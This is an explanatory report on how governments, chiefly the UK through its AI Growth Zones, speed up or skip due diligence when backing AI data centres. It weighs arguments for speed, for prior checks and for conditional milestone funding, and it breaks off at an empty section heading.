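# Speed and due diligence in government backing for AI infrastructure

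## How governments back AI infrastructure and what they normally check

AI infrastructure consists of the data centres, specialised chips, power supply and network links needed to train and run AI models. Since 2023, more and more governments have competed to host it by offering developers land, electricity, money and quick decisions. Before a government commits to a project, it normally carries out due diligence, checking the partner, the price, the site and the plan. This can take months or years, and governments that fear losing a project to a faster rival look for ways to shorten these checks.

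A data centre is a warehouse-like building for computing equipment. *Data centres*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Clark, 2026), distinguishes AI data centres from those that organisations run for themselves, those that rent out space, and the "hyperscale" sites of cloud providers such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. An AI data centre mainly houses accelerators, chips that perform many simple calculations at once and are usually graphics processing units (GPUs). Servers hold the chips, and fast network links join thousands of them so that they can work on one model. The site also contains storage, cooling plant, transformers and a line to the grid. Nvidia, the US company that dominates the design of these chips, sells the computing interior to governments as an "AI factory", and some of these packages take as little as 90 days to deploy, according to *The Commercial Landscape of AI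 Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026). Permission to connect to the UK grid can take years, which is why so much government help concerns power.

People in the industry state a data centre's size in megawatts (MW) because the power a site can draw limits the equipment it can run. A chip count would soon be out of date, since operators replace chips with newer designs while the grid connection stays the same. Engineers divide a site's total electricity use by the electricity its computers use to get its Power Usage Effectiveness. At a ratio of 1.3, which the UK government wants new sites not to exceed, a 500 MW site has about 385 MW for computing, and the rest goes to cooling and losses.

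The UK has about 2,000 MW (2 gigawatts, or GW) of data centre capacity. *What are data centres and how sustainable are they?*, from Parliament's science office, POST, counts around 450 large data centres, so the average is below 5 MW. Senedd Research's *Data centres in Wales* lists much larger planned sites, of between 148 MW and about 600 MW. The law firm Slaughter and May equates 500 MW with the electricity needs of roughly 2 million homes.

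### Why states want one at home

In HM Treasury's *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026), the UK government gives two main reasons for backing domestic data centres. First, health care, defence and other critical services will depend on AI, and ministers do not want them to rely entirely on sites abroad. Second, a country with its own data centres has more options if computing power runs short worldwide. The government estimates that the UK will need 6 GW of AI data centre capacity by 2030, three times its current data centre capacity for all purposes.

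Researchers at the think tank Chatham House find other motives in national strategies: economic growth, better public services, models that handle local languages, and bargaining power with the United States and China. Many governments also worry about foreign laws such as the US CLOUD Act of 2018, which lets American authorities compel US-headquartered companies to hand over data wherever they store it.

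Building a data centre at home does not resolve that last worry if an American company runs it. US companies operate 48% of the 775 data centre projects outside the United States in a dataset compiled by Richardson, Yi and colleagues for *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*. Chatham House accordingly describes the gain from foreign-built sites as partial sovereignty. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) go further in *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?*, arguing that almost no country can control every layer from minerals to models, and that states which try may end up with stranded or underused investments.

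Sovereign AI is a state's effort to have AI computing power, models or data under its own control, or at least its own jurisdiction. Most of the states that pursue it are middle powers, meaning states with real influence and resources that cannot match the United States or China in AI. The group has no fixed membership. Chatham House's list ranges from Singapore and the United Kingdom, third and fourth in one global AI ranking, to Vietnam, which is 58th. It also includes the European Union, which Tanner and colleagues place with the two superpowers.

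The best count of such efforts comes from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Its *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) covers only projects outside the United States and China in which a government has signed or published a document (a law, contract or memorandum) and contributed support (money, land, a tax credit or computing time). CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) reports 184 projects in 67 countries by mid-2026, up from one in January 2023. Governments started 41 projects in the first half of 2026, down from a peak of 51 in the second half of 2025 but more than in all of 2024.

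CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, the index's public page, classifies 59% of projects as infrastructure, 32% as models and 9% as data. Infrastructure made up 80% of new projects in the first half of 2026.

These figures count large and small projects equally. An infrastructure project with a public budget qualifies at $2 million, so a university computing scheme in Cape Town with a grant of about $4.2 million counts the same as an Abu Dhabi government cloud with a budget of $3.54 billion. Ten countries account for roughly 90% of the disclosed money, and the United Arab Emirates and Japan alone for nearly two-thirds. These sums mix announced plans with money that governments have already spent. At least a few of the 45 projects added to the index by August were older ones that the first edition lacked, since Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, by one of the index's compilers,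 gives 139 projects for the April 2026 launch.

### What a state can offer

The cheapest way for a government to back a project is through permission and access. It can set land aside, speed up planning decisions, move the project forward in the queue for a grid connection, or cut its electricity price. Little of this appears in a budget, but a place in the queue that goes to one project is not available to another.

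Governments can back AI infrastructure in several ways, each with different risks for the state. A grant is gone once the company has spent it, unless the contract includes milestone payments, which release money only at agreed stages, or a clawback, which lets the government recover the money if the company breaks its promises. A tax break costs nothing until the site exists, but it can then cost a great deal. *Mapping the UK's data centres build out*, from the British trade policy research centre CITP, cites US deals worth about $10 billion that received at least $811 million in tax abatements for an estimated 837 permanent jobs, or close to $1 million a job. With a loan or a guarantee, the state bears the loss if the borrower fails, and with equity it also shares the gains. Saudi Arabia has gone furthest with equity, as its sovereign wealth fund owns all of the AI company HUMAIN. A state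 can also promise to buy computing time, which gives a developer a customer, and that is what its bankers most want to see.

Governments also use export licences and memoranda of understanding. An export licence is permission to ship controlled goods to a named buyer, and for advanced AI chips the US government usually decides whether to grant it. US controls on Nvidia chips caused long delays to Kazakhstan's first supercomputer. A memorandum of understanding is a signed statement of intent that usually creates no legal duty. It costs almost nothing to sign, and ministers can announce it the same day.

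### AI Growth Zones, from application to help

The United Kingdom's AI Growth Zones combine many of these forms of help in one scheme. A zone is an area that the government chooses for large data centres. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) runs the programme, which opened for applications on 30 April 2025. Local and regional authorities can apply, and so can companies such as data centre developers and energy firms.

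The UK government's guidance for applicants, *AI Growth Zones* (2025), sets a high bar for entry. Applicants must show that their site will have access to at least 500 MW by 2030, a quarter of the country's current data centre capacity. They can prove this with either a letter from the grid operator confirming a connection or a documented plan for power that bypasses the public grid. They also need written confirmation from the local water company, at least 100 acres available for building by 2028, title deeds or similar proof of control, and letters of support from local authorities. Planning permission can come later if the applicant has a credible plan to get it by 2028. Officials then weigh the local benefits and any help the applicant wants from the state. In 2025 they said that the government's ability to speed up grid connections was "extremely limited" and that a site that depended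 on it was unlikely to be viable.

Within months the government had changed its approach. In DSIT's *Delivering AI Growth Zones* (2025), a policy paper of November 2025, quicker power is the first item on offer, and DSIT expects the whole package to cut the wait by up to five years. The help takes these forms:

- Grid priority. Zones get first call on capacity that other projects give up, and the network can hold future capacity for them at a particular connection point. DSIT is also exploring ways for developers to build their own high-voltage lines. Every data centre in a zone qualifies for extra engineering support through a new Connections Accelerator Service.
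- Cheaper electricity. From April 2027, if legislation is ready, a large site would pay up to £24 less per megawatt-hour in Scotland, £16 in Cumbria and £14 in the North East.
- Planning. The government proposed to give zones significant weight in national policy, put £4.5 million into a team of specialists to help local planners, and said it would protect land against rival uses. Ministers can "call in" an application, which means taking the decision away from the local authority.
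- Local money. Each zone gets up to an initial £5 million for skills and AI adoption. English councils keep all the growth in business rates, the tax on commercial property, for 25 years, which DSIT puts at £5 million to £10 million a year per completed site.
- A single contact point. A delivery unit finds sites and investors, assesses them, and gives each chosen zone an account manager and a taskforce.
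- Public finance. The National Wealth Fund and UK Export Finance, two state lenders, will explore co-financing.

Scottish wind farms sometimes generate more power than the grid can carry south, and paying for that mismatch adds to everyone's bills. A data centre in Scotland would use the power locally, so DSIT would pass the saving on to it through the electricity discount and says other customers will pay nothing extra. That holds only if the saving is at least as large as the discount. DSIT's headline figure of £80 million a year for a 500 MW site fits the Scottish rate if the site runs at about three-quarters of its maximum load all year. The business rates rule also means that the council deciding a planning application will often gain from approving it.

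By November 2026 the government had designated five zones. In October it extended similar help beyond them through the Data Centre Covenant, a voluntary set of five tests on energy costs, community benefit, environment, jobs and security. "Strategic" data centres that pass can get reserved grid capacity, and "exceptionally strategic" ones may generate power on site while they wait. At publication the government had yet to define "strategic", and Bot Mutiny's *UK Data Centre Covenant Sets Five Tests for Data Centres* (2026) found no penalty for missing a test. A Scottish campaigner interviewed in Alexander's *'Completely lacking in teeth'* (2026) made the same complaint. The government can withhold the extra help, but how much leverage that gives it depends on how it defines "strategic".

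### The checks and who makes them

Five kinds of check normally stand between a proposal and a public commitment. They belong to different bodies, which rarely see the whole deal.

To check the company and its finances, the sponsoring department asks whether the partner has the money, experience and customers it claims. A public lender does its own checks before it lends. Applicants for an AI Growth Zone must describe their team, staffing and plans for things going wrong, but the published list of evidence does not include company accounts, proof of funding or a signed customer. Ofgem, the energy regulator, has since proposed a cruder and perhaps better test. In *Curate* (2026), it consults on a commitment fee and milestones for data centres in the grid queue, to deter speculative projects.

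Competition checks cover whether other suppliers had a chance to bid and whether public money distorts the market. The public body that signs a contract is responsible for the bidding. Where the law allows, it can skip bidding and give the contract to one supplier, which is called a direct award. In the EU, the European Commission must generally approve large subsidies. In the UK, the body granting a large subsidy assesses it, and the competition authority gives non-binding advice. Designating a growth zone is not a purchase. DSIT judges sites against its criteria as applications arrive, and UK government guidance sets no closing date, so sites do not compete in a single round.

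Security vetting checks whether a partner, owner, supplier or site exposes the state to espionage, diversion of technology, coercion or attack. Most rich countries have an office that screens foreign investment, and the UK's is in the Cabinet Office. Cybersecurity agencies advise on equipment, and the US Commerce Department vets buyers itself before it licenses chips. The growth zone criteria do not mention security vetting, though officials may do it separately. Planned British rules would give data centre operators security and resilience duties. PublicTechnology's *Budget 2025* (2025) reports that Ofcom and DSIT will oversee these duties, and under a UK government policy paper operators would have to report serious incidents. The duties apply to data centres that are already operating, so they do not help a minister decide whom to work with.

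Environmental checks and public consultation fall mainly to planning authorities. The developer of a large project may have to prepare an environmental impact assessment, a study of likely harm that the public can comment on before anyone grants permission. In England the local authority usually decides, but developers can opt into a national route where the Secretary of State decides instead. On that route, national policy creates a strong presumption in favour of projects that meet the need, according to *Planning Data Centres in the UK* by the law firm Travers Smith.

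No public body is naturally responsible for the last kind, safety conditions on the AI itself. These are duties attached to public backing, such as protecting model files, allowing tests or reporting incidents. Planners look at the building and the grid operator looks at the load, and neither has a reason to ask which models will run inside, so a safety condition exists only if the sponsoring department writes it into the deal. In the British scheme, the covenant's security test comes closest. It covers computing access for public services and cooperation with the National Cyber Security Centre, but not the testing of models.

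### Five ways to save time

When a government promises to go faster, it can do quite different things to a check, with different consequences.

1. Omit it. Nobody does the work, and whatever it would have turned up stays unknown. A categorical exclusion in US law comes close to this: officials presume that a whole class of projects has no significant effect and prepare no full study of the individual one.
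2. Narrow it. Officials still make the check but ask fewer questions, consult fewer people or settle part of the answer beforehand. Once national policy accepts that the country needs data centres, an objector gets little from arguing that it does not.
3. Do it in advance for a whole area. The first developer to arrive finds part of the work done, which is also the idea behind the EU's acceleration zones. The weakness is that officials study a place before they know exactly what someone will build there, or who, and their findings age.
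4. Run checks in parallel. Planners, grid engineers and security officials work at the same time instead of waiting for one another. No information is lost. If one check fails late, though, the money spent on the rest is wasted.
5. Postpone it until after the announcement. The check may be as thorough as ever, but by then a minister has stood beside the company and named a figure. Saying no has become expensive, and the company knows it.

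DSIT wants to see whether national planning decisions on the largest projects can take 12 months instead of 18. Saving those six months would require asking fewer questions, running more checks at the same time, or adding staff. Adding staff is the least troubling option because it speeds up a check without changing it, and the £4.5 million planning team is a small example. Calling in an application moves the decision from the council to ministers, which saves time only if ministers decide faster.

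One project can combine several of these. For example, the applicant for a growth zone site that still lacks planning permission has had to provide evidence on power, water and land for the area, though the government may not yet have known which company would occupy the buildings. National policy leaves less room to dispute whether the development is needed, and the environmental review of the buildings themselves comes after the government has announced the zone.

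## The case for moving fast and the case for checking first

Most people in this debate want to change the checks without abolishing them. They disagree about whether it is worse for a country to back a bad project in a hurry or to lose a good one through delay. The US and UK governments, the European Commission, data centre operators and several think tanks mostly fear losing good projects. Anti-corruption and environmental groups and export-control specialists mostly fear backing bad ones, as do public auditors, who have to examine the deals that went wrong.

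### Why governments hurry

Matt Clifford, the British prime minister's AI adviser, summed up the government's view as "speed is everything" when AI Growth Zones opened for applications (Think Digital Partners, *Government kickstarts next phase of AI Growth Zones*, 2025). That November DSIT wrote that its ambitions were "not deliverable unless we peel back regulatory frictions". The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty, Security, Scale* (2025) had already described a "now-or-never moment" and proposed a separate planning and environmental process for growth zones, with a decision within eight months.

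The White House's *Executive Order 14318* (2025) promises a rapid build-out of data centres "by easing Federal regulatory burdens". Under the order, agencies are to presume that federal aid worth less than half of a project's cost does not trigger an environmental review. President Trump also revoked a six-month-old order by President Biden that had opened federal land to AI data centres built alongside clean energy. The European Commission wants to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years, partly through acceleration zones in every member state. This summary of the Commission's plan comes from *EU's data centre expansion will fast-track profits and power*, a critique by SOMO, a Dutch group that researches multinational companies.

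The economic argument for moving fast starts from the short life of AI chips. Operators replace chips and servers every three to six years, so equipment that sits without power loses a large part of its useful life. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, gives the fullest estimate of the cost of delay, modelling a 100 MW AI data centre over twelve years in ten countries. In the United States, a one-year delay costs the site about $550 million, or 5.5% of its lifetime value of roughly $10 billion. Doubling the electricity price costs $441 million, and losing state tax breaks costs $338 million.

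Such a site earns nearly $200 million a month when it first reaches full capacity. A delay mostly postpones that income, so the loss is much smaller than a year's revenue. But income is worth less the later it arrives, interest on borrowed money builds up, and a company that trains its own models falls behind its rivals.

The $550 million is a better guide to the cost of waiting for power than to the cost of due diligence. Chips usually arrive at the end of construction, so a slow planning decision does not normally leave them idle. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect this to change as operators sign longer supply contracts with fixed delivery dates. Their estimates of how long each country takes also leave out early land permitting and planning, which companies seldom disclose. The company bears the loss from a delay. The public loses something smaller, such as a year of tax revenue, but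 has another year in which it can say no.

Developers can also take their projects elsewhere. The Tony Blair Institute lists reasons they might avoid Britain, including industrial electricity at four times the US price and waits of up to a decade for a grid connection. Lowering electricity prices is expensive for a government, but deciding sooner adds little to its budget. Phillips-Robins and colleagues advise governments to compete on time without spending public money, because a site that gets power quickly will earn enough without subsidies. This is a serious argument for speed, since a state that offers only a quick decision has less money at stake if the company fails.

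The European Data Centre Association, a trade body for operators, welcomed the Commission's zones in a statement (EUDCA, 2026) but pressed for clearer timelines for each stage of permitting. Developers can plan around a long review if they know when it will end.

Ministers in middle powers most often argue from their dependence on other countries. DSIT wants enough computing power on British soil for "resilience from global shocks". A state cannot store AI services as it can oil, so users feel any interruption at once. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI strategy for middle powers, warns that a foreign supplier may raise its prices, ration a scarce supply, or cut a country off. He sees competition among suppliers as the remedy for high prices, and thinks data centres at home help most against rationing, though they involve costly trade-offs. No middle power can fully protect itself against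 a cut-off. Phillips-Robins and colleagues add that a government can more easily tax, inspect and bargain with a company that has invested in its territory than with one that serves it from abroad.

They also argue that a clear lead over authoritarian states would give democracies more room for oversight, because a closer race puts more pressure on them to cut corners on the safety of powerful AI. They therefore want democracies to gain ground on their rivals, not the whole world to build faster.

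Finally, supporters of speed doubt that the months spent on reviews produce much scrutiny. In the talk *Compute in America*, Datta, a researcher at the Institute for Progress, blames US permitting delays on the risk of lawsuits and cites the Cardinal-Hickory Creek transmission line, which took a decade to approve. *America's AI Future Needs Faster Permitting*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, relays proposals to enforce deadlines and remove duplicate environmental studies. The AI company Anthropic complains that overlapping federal, state and local permits add years. DSIT complains that local planners often lack the expertise to judge large data centres, which makes their decisions slow and inconsistent. Supporters can also point to Indiana, where construction and air-quality permitting for an Amazon site built for Anthropic went ahead in parallel, and nearly 500 MW was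 running within eighteen months.

These examples concern power lines, permits and planning. They are good reasons to merge duplicate studies and hire more planners, but not to skip checks on a company's accounts or owners.

### Why others want the checks first

The case for checking first begins with decisions that a government cannot reverse. The Balanced Economy Project's *Big Finance and Big Tech are Looting the AI Boom* warns of "irreversible damage" from data centres and a growing dependence on a few firms. It points out that data centres used 22% of Ireland's electricity in 2024 and that some London housing developments had to pause because local grids were full. More careful approval might not have prevented either. But a regulator is unlikely to disconnect a working data centre to make room for flats, so the time to weigh competing uses is before it is connected.

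Export-control specialists apply the same reasoning to technology. In *Global Compute and National Security*, written for CNAS, Egan (2025) favours selling American chips widely but warns that smuggling has given China illegal access to advanced ones. In May 2025 the US government announced AI partnerships with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. The Emirati deal included a 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi and imports of 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. Egan wrote in July that officials were still developing the details and the security measures. Refusing later export licences would not recover chips already diverted or model files already copied.

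Another worry is that the people who announce a deal seldom have to answer for it. In September 2025 Keir Starmer's government announced a growth zone in the North East of England and said it was set to attract up to £20 billion. The anti-corruption group Spotlight on Corruption later used a freedom of information request to find out what the figure meant. EuropeanPowell (2026), a blogger who advised on the group's report, explains in *Zoned by the Applicants* that it was DSIT's estimate of the extra investment needed to use the site's electricity supply, and that nobody had committed the money. Ten large data centres in the region had received planning permission six months before the announcement. A year after it, Starmer was no longer prime minister, and Andy Burnham's government had inherited the zone and the estimate.

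An inflated estimate does the public little harm in itself, but it makes a later failure harder to admit. Leicht describes how a government that has put a couple of hundred million into an AI model is tempted to wait another year, because closing it would mean admitting that the money was wasted.

Developers also know more about their own projects than officials do. A developer knows whether it has the money, a customer and a firm claim on the land, while officials know only what the developer has told them. If a government drops its financial checks to save three months, a sound developer gets its approval three months sooner, but an unsound one gets an approval it would otherwise have been refused. Unsound developers therefore have more reason to apply, so the quality of applicants falls, and officials no longer have the checks that would have shown them the decline.

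The queue for power suggests that many proposals may be weak. Industry insiders told Phillips-Robins and colleagues that two-thirds of data centre power requests "vanish" when developers have to pay. That figure is anecdotal, but DSIT also describes the British queue as vastly oversubscribed and full of speculative demand. Secrecy widens the gap in knowledge. SOMO cites an investigation by the journalists' group Investigate Europe, which found that Microsoft had successfully lobbied the EU to treat key information about data centres as confidential.

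A government also loses bargaining power once it announces a deal, and the order of commitments makes this worse for data centres than for many other projects. The state sets aside land and grid capacity early, while the company buys the chips late, and computing equipment makes up about 80% of the capital cost. For much of the project, the state has given most of what it promised while the developer has spent only a small part of its budget.

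A government may fail to win concessions from a company even if it asks before approving a project. When Dutch local authorities asked companies applying for building permits to reserve some server space for Dutch and European users, the American operator Equinix refused, according to SOMO. Such a request is unlikely to work unless officials are prepared to withhold the permit.

### The call for a pause

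Some critics want governments to stop approving projects until better rules exist. Spotlight on Corruption's *Zoned Out*, published in October 2026, calls for a pause on new AI Growth Zones and new AI data centres until the UK government sets strict criteria for them. The group's main complaint is that businesses dominate access to ministers, but it also wants the government to publish environmental and social assessments for the whole programme and for each zone. The Balanced Economy Project wants to halt new large-scale approvals "until governance has caught up". SOMO would stop only those EU data centres that large technology companies own, commission or mainly use.

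The British petition *Introduce urgent moratorium on AI Data Centres and BESS* calls for nearly the opposite of what Spotlight on Corruption wants, because it treats growth zones as the better-supervised part of the system rather than as the problem. It seeks a halt to data centres and battery storage sites outside the zones, where the petitioner, Cottle-Hunkin, believes developers may escape scrutiny, and an investigation of how every proposal is financed. It has gathered 32,762 signatures.

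One argument for pausing approvals, rather than tightening the rules along the way, is timing. Announcing stricter rules for next year gives developers a reason to apply this year, so the projects that most need the new rules may escape them. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive order* (2026) describes New York State's pause of up to one year on environmental permits for projects of 50 MW or more, while officials prepare a general impact statement with consistent standards. Nearly 12 GW of data centre requests were waiting for a connection in the state by May 2026, according to Linklaters' *New York becomes first U.S. state to impose a statewide data center*.

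Other American governments have gone less far or acted sooner. The city council in Boise, Idaho, approved a pause on "mega data centers" in November when it had no applications to consider, so it gave up no project that it knew of. Memphis councillors split 6–6 on an 18-month pause and settled for 135 days. *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026) describes both cases. In Washington state, the governor backs tighter regulation, but environmental justice groups want a moratorium (Sundberg, 2026, *Ferguson Backs Data Center Regulations, Advocates Push Moratorium*). New York legislators think their state's pause is too weak and have sent the governor a stricter bill (Dalban, 2026, *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far*).

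Voters have mostly sided with the critics. By mid-November 2026, Americans had voted on 47 local measures on data centres, and 46 went against development, according to *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (McCauley, 2026). Such measures tend to reach the ballot where opposition is already organised, so the tally overstates national opposition. Politicians have still noticed, and Data Center Watch (2026) found in *Support for Data Center Regulation Gains Ground in 2026 Midterm Elections* that 35% of the governors elected in November support bans or moratoria and another 59% support regulation or conditions.

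The British government answered the petition in September 2026 by saying "We will not pause data centre or BESS approvals" (BESS stands for battery energy storage systems). *Burnham won't pause UK data centres as jobs claims disputed* (Stan, 2026) reports that Burnham took the same position that month. The disputed claims came from techUK, an industry association. A report by Verdant estimated that data centres would create a quarter of the jobs techUK projected. *UK has no plans to slow down AI data center construction* (Chen, 2026) quotes the growth minister calling data centres "essential infrastructure" in November.

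*Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them* (2026), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argues against pauses. It accepts that data centres do strain power systems but calls bans and caps blunt responses to problems with technical solutions. It also argues that critics blame the wrong thing for household bills, since market rules decide who pays for new grid capacity. With an open-ended pause, nobody can say when governance has caught up, and officials with no deadline may take years. New York's order at least has an end date and requires officials to produce a document.

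### How each side answers the other

Supporters of speed answer the argument about irreversible decisions by saying that waiting is irreversible too. The Tony Blair Institute warned in 2025 that if Britain waits until demand is high, it will be too late to build. Critics can accept this for a country with no computing power and still question the urgency of a particular site, because turning down one developer in March does not stop a better one from building in September. The supporters' argument is stronger for the grid, because a power line that nobody orders this year will be missing in the 2030s.

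Advocates of speed have a better answer on weak applicants, because slow procedures do not keep speculators out. A place in a slow, cheap queue is valuable, and a developer with no customer loses little by waiting, while a sound one with offers from other countries leaves. Fees do deter speculators, which is why Phillips-Robins and colleagues recommend charging them at project milestones and Ofgem has proposed a commitment fee in Britain. This largely answers the argument for keeping procedures slow, but there is still a case for checking applicants' accounts, because a company can pay a fee with borrowed money.

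Supporters of speed say that a government can offer quick decisions in exchange for concessions. *The Compute Coalition* makes this argument about permits in general, and rebuilding.tech's *Establishing Special Compute Zones* proposes giving American developers fast permits and help with financing in return for commitments to protect AI systems against foreign states. The exchange works only if the government settles the terms before it speeds up the process.

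Critics answer the argument about dependence by asking who will own and use the new sites. The consultancy McKinsey expects the largest technology firms to account for 65% of European data centre demand by 2028, according to SOMO. The operator DATA4 presents itself as a French champion of European sovereignty, but the Bermuda-registered Brookfield Infrastructure holds all its voting rights. Carnegie's researchers accept that a host state does not automatically control the models trained on its soil and that the chips will still come from foreign suppliers. Their remaining argument is that the host can tax and inspect the site, which counts for more if officials write those rights into the deal.

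SOMO also disputes that Europe is short of capacity. It cites research by the Dutch think tank Leitmotiv, which found that data centres in the Netherlands use only about a third of the grid capacity reserved for them. That weakens the case for reserving more power for the industry, but it is less convincing as evidence that Europe has enough computing power for AI, because an older building with spare room may not have the cooling or power density that AI chips need. A government could instead take back unused capacity for new sites, as DSIT already plans to do with speculative projects.

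Critics of moving fast argue that reviews are worth the delay because people who are left out early object later. In July 2026 the city council of Clarksville, Arkansas, authorised up to $50 billion in bonds for one data centre project and up to $5 billion for a related one. Residents gathered 425 signatures against each decision and forced a public vote on both, according to McCauley. A developer may well prefer a long consultation to a referendum after the financing is agreed.

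Critics could also argue, following the Carnegie paper's own reasoning, that if what matters is a country's position relative to its rivals, a middle power gains from speed only while others stay slow. If Britain, Canada and Finland all cut six months of checking, projects start sooner in all three, but investors still rank them in the same order, and each country misses whatever those checks would have found.

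The two camps agree on more than their slogans suggest. Phillips-Robins and colleagues admit that shortened reviews might miss environmental risks and hurried connections might strain old equipment. In the foreword to the Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* (2026), Blair promises a lasting advantage to countries that move fast, but a few pages later the researchers warn that governments may lock themselves into systems too costly to change. Egan wants tighter security but also more exports.

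### The questions of fact that divide them

Part of the disagreement is about values, such as how much a quiet landscape or a cheaper electricity bill should count against national computing power. Evidence cannot settle that part, but it can help with four other questions.

1. **Does haste make deals fail?** Critics believe that hurried governments pick worse partners and pay more. Supporters of speed reply that slow projects fail too, often because the market moved while officials deliberated. A list of rushed failures cannot decide this on its own, since rushed successes attract less attention. What matters is whether the failures came from something that an ordinary check would have caught.
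2. **Which checks do governments really lose?** The two sides often describe the same reform differently, and even critics do not agree. SOMO writes that the Commission's zones would bypass environmental assessment and community consultation, while the Balanced Economy Project describes Commission proposals for faster assessments and a 90-day cap on consultation. If governments mostly run the same checks in parallel, much of the case against speed falls away. If they skip the checks on a partner's money and owners, the complaints about slow permits are no defence.
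3. **Can governments add conditions later?** The British government attached its covenant tests nearly a year after it launched the growth zone package, which suggests that they can. It relied on new benefits that it could still withhold, though, and the tests are voluntary, even though ministers had considered compelling data centres to invest in local communities, according to Collins (2026), in *UK considering forcing data centers to invest in local communities*. A company that has installed its chips has a great deal to lose and may accept new duties. One that has only a promise from a minister can threaten to leave.
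4. **Does speed win the investment?** If developers choose countries mainly by how soon they can switch on, each month saved has a real value to the host. Demand, electricity prices or the location of customers may matter more. Grid equipment may also be the true bottleneck, in which case faster paperwork changes little. Some projects would have come anyway, and the Tony Blair Institute itself warned against using growth zones as a label for those. For such a project, a government that drops a check gets nothing in return.

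## The case for quick approval with binding conditions

A government can approve a project within weeks but withhold most of its money, and any control over sensitive technology, until the company has proved that it has financing, a customer and a secure site. Supporters and critics of speed both tend to treat approval as the moment when a government commits itself, but on this third view, the amount a state can lose before it finishes its checks matters more than how long they take.

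This position has no single name, and its closest supporters work in different fields. The UK's National Audit Office, which audits public spending, reached it by studying emergencies. Fraud in the accounts it audits rose from £5.5 billion in the two years before the COVID-19 pandemic to £21 billion in the two years after, of which £7.3 billion came from temporary pandemic schemes. Even so, its *Lessons learned* (2024) accepts that officials in a crisis will sometimes act before due diligence is complete. It recommends that they record which checks they have postponed and when they will return to them. It also recommends agreeing the principles of inspection and clawback with partners before a scheme opens, because goodwill is strongest at the start. Governments competing for data centres have less excuse for postponing checks than they would in a pandemic, but the same method would work.

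Mazzucato and Rodrik (2023), in *Industrial Policy with Conditionalities*, want governments to attach conditions to any support they give firms. Their aim is public benefit rather than speed, but they distinguish conditions a firm must meet to qualify from those it must keep meeting afterwards, and quick approval depends on the second kind. They also warn that a "shopping list" of conditions stifles innovation. Such a list can also drive away bidders. South Korea had to relax the terms of a tender for a national computing centre after no company bid.

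*U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025), a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, makes the clearest case for this view in AI policy. Chavez, who used to lead public policy at Google Cloud, fears that slow American rules will drive customers to Huawei and Alibaba, and recommends "implementing basic safeguards first and adding governance sophistication over time".

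### Preparing the site and overlapping the reviews

A government can do much of the slow work, such as assembling and surveying land and bringing in power and water, before any investor is waiting. Hazeldine (2024), in *Local Government Incentives in North Carolina*, advises councils to extend utilities and prepare sites rather than only hand out cash. If a company then fails, the council still has a serviced site to offer the next one.

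Early studies of a site are wasted if nobody wants to build there. They also may not fit the project that arrives, so officials can set limits on power, water and noise in advance and require a full review of any project that exceeds them.

If reviews run in parallel and ministers sign once the planners have finished, security officials who are still working come under pressure to agree. The contract should therefore list the checks, known to lawyers as conditions precedent, that must all be complete before the state owes anything.

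### Paying in stages

Milestone payments do the most to limit a loss. The US energy research agency ARPA-E, one of Mazzucato and Rodrik's examples, pays in phases, visits projects and can withdraw funding from those that fall behind. For a data centre, suitable milestones would be a signed customer, completed financing, a live grid connection and installed chips, because an outsider can verify each one.

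Fisker Automotive, a Californian maker of electric cars, won a $529 million loan from the US Energy Department in 2009 on these terms. The department had paid out $192 million when it stopped in June 2011, and it lost $139 million after recovering some of the money (Daly, 2013, *Energy loses $139M on loan to electric car maker*). The failure of Solyndra, a solar panel maker that the government also backed, cost it $528 million. The department credited its "rigorous milestones" for limiting the Fisker loss, in a statement quoted by the Center for Public Integrity (2013). But documents released by a congressional committee showed that officials took four months to realise that Fisker had missed a crucial production target, and paid it another $32 million in that time, according to Daly's *Obama administration missed clues on Fisker* (2013).

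NASA did better with Rocketplane Kistler, one of two companies it chose in 2006 to develop cargo flights to the International Space Station. *NASA Gives Rocketplane Kistler Termination Notice* describes how payment depended on financial as well as technical milestones, and the company struggled to raise private money. NASA ended the agreement in October 2007 and offered the remaining $174.7 million to new bidders, Satellite Today (2007) reported. *Orbital To Pull Out of Rocketplane Kistler's COTS Team* gives the original commitment as $207 million, so NASA had spent about $32 million on a partner that could not finance the project. Even with stage payments, NASA asked for another $312 million for the whole programme in 2010, 62% above its first estimate, according to the House Science Committee (2011).

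The method has since protected Britain from losses on Britishvolt, a battery start-up that collapsed before drawing its grant. Germany, by contrast, had already lent heavily to the Swedish battery maker Northvolt when it failed.

A clawback is weaker than a milestone because the company already has the money. Officials must prove a breach, demand repayment and perhaps go to court, and if the company is insolvent, they join its other creditors. A government can also lower the target shortly before the company misses it, in which case no repayment falls due.

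Mazzucato and Rodrik favour equity stakes and other ways of sharing gains. In 2023 they cited the US CHIPS Act, which subsidises semiconductor factories, as an example because large recipients had to give the government part of any unusually high returns. But shares are a poor safeguard because they lose their value when the project fails, and they give the government a financial reason to go easy on the company.

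The American chipmaker Intel's grant under that law is a warning that the government can loosen conditions after agreeing to them. In November 2024 the Commerce Department agreed to pay up to $7.865 billion as Intel's projects reached set stages. Nine months later, according to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing with the US markets regulator, the department dropped the milestones and the sharing of cash flow, released $5.695 billion early, and took about 275 million shares and a warrant to buy more. It kept limits on dividends, share buybacks and expansion in certain foreign countries. It also kept a clawback for unfinished projects, but now counted each project as complete once Intel had spent $7.865 billion on all of them together. Intel certified in the same deal that it had already spent that much, which left the clawback with little effect.

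### Keeping control after approval

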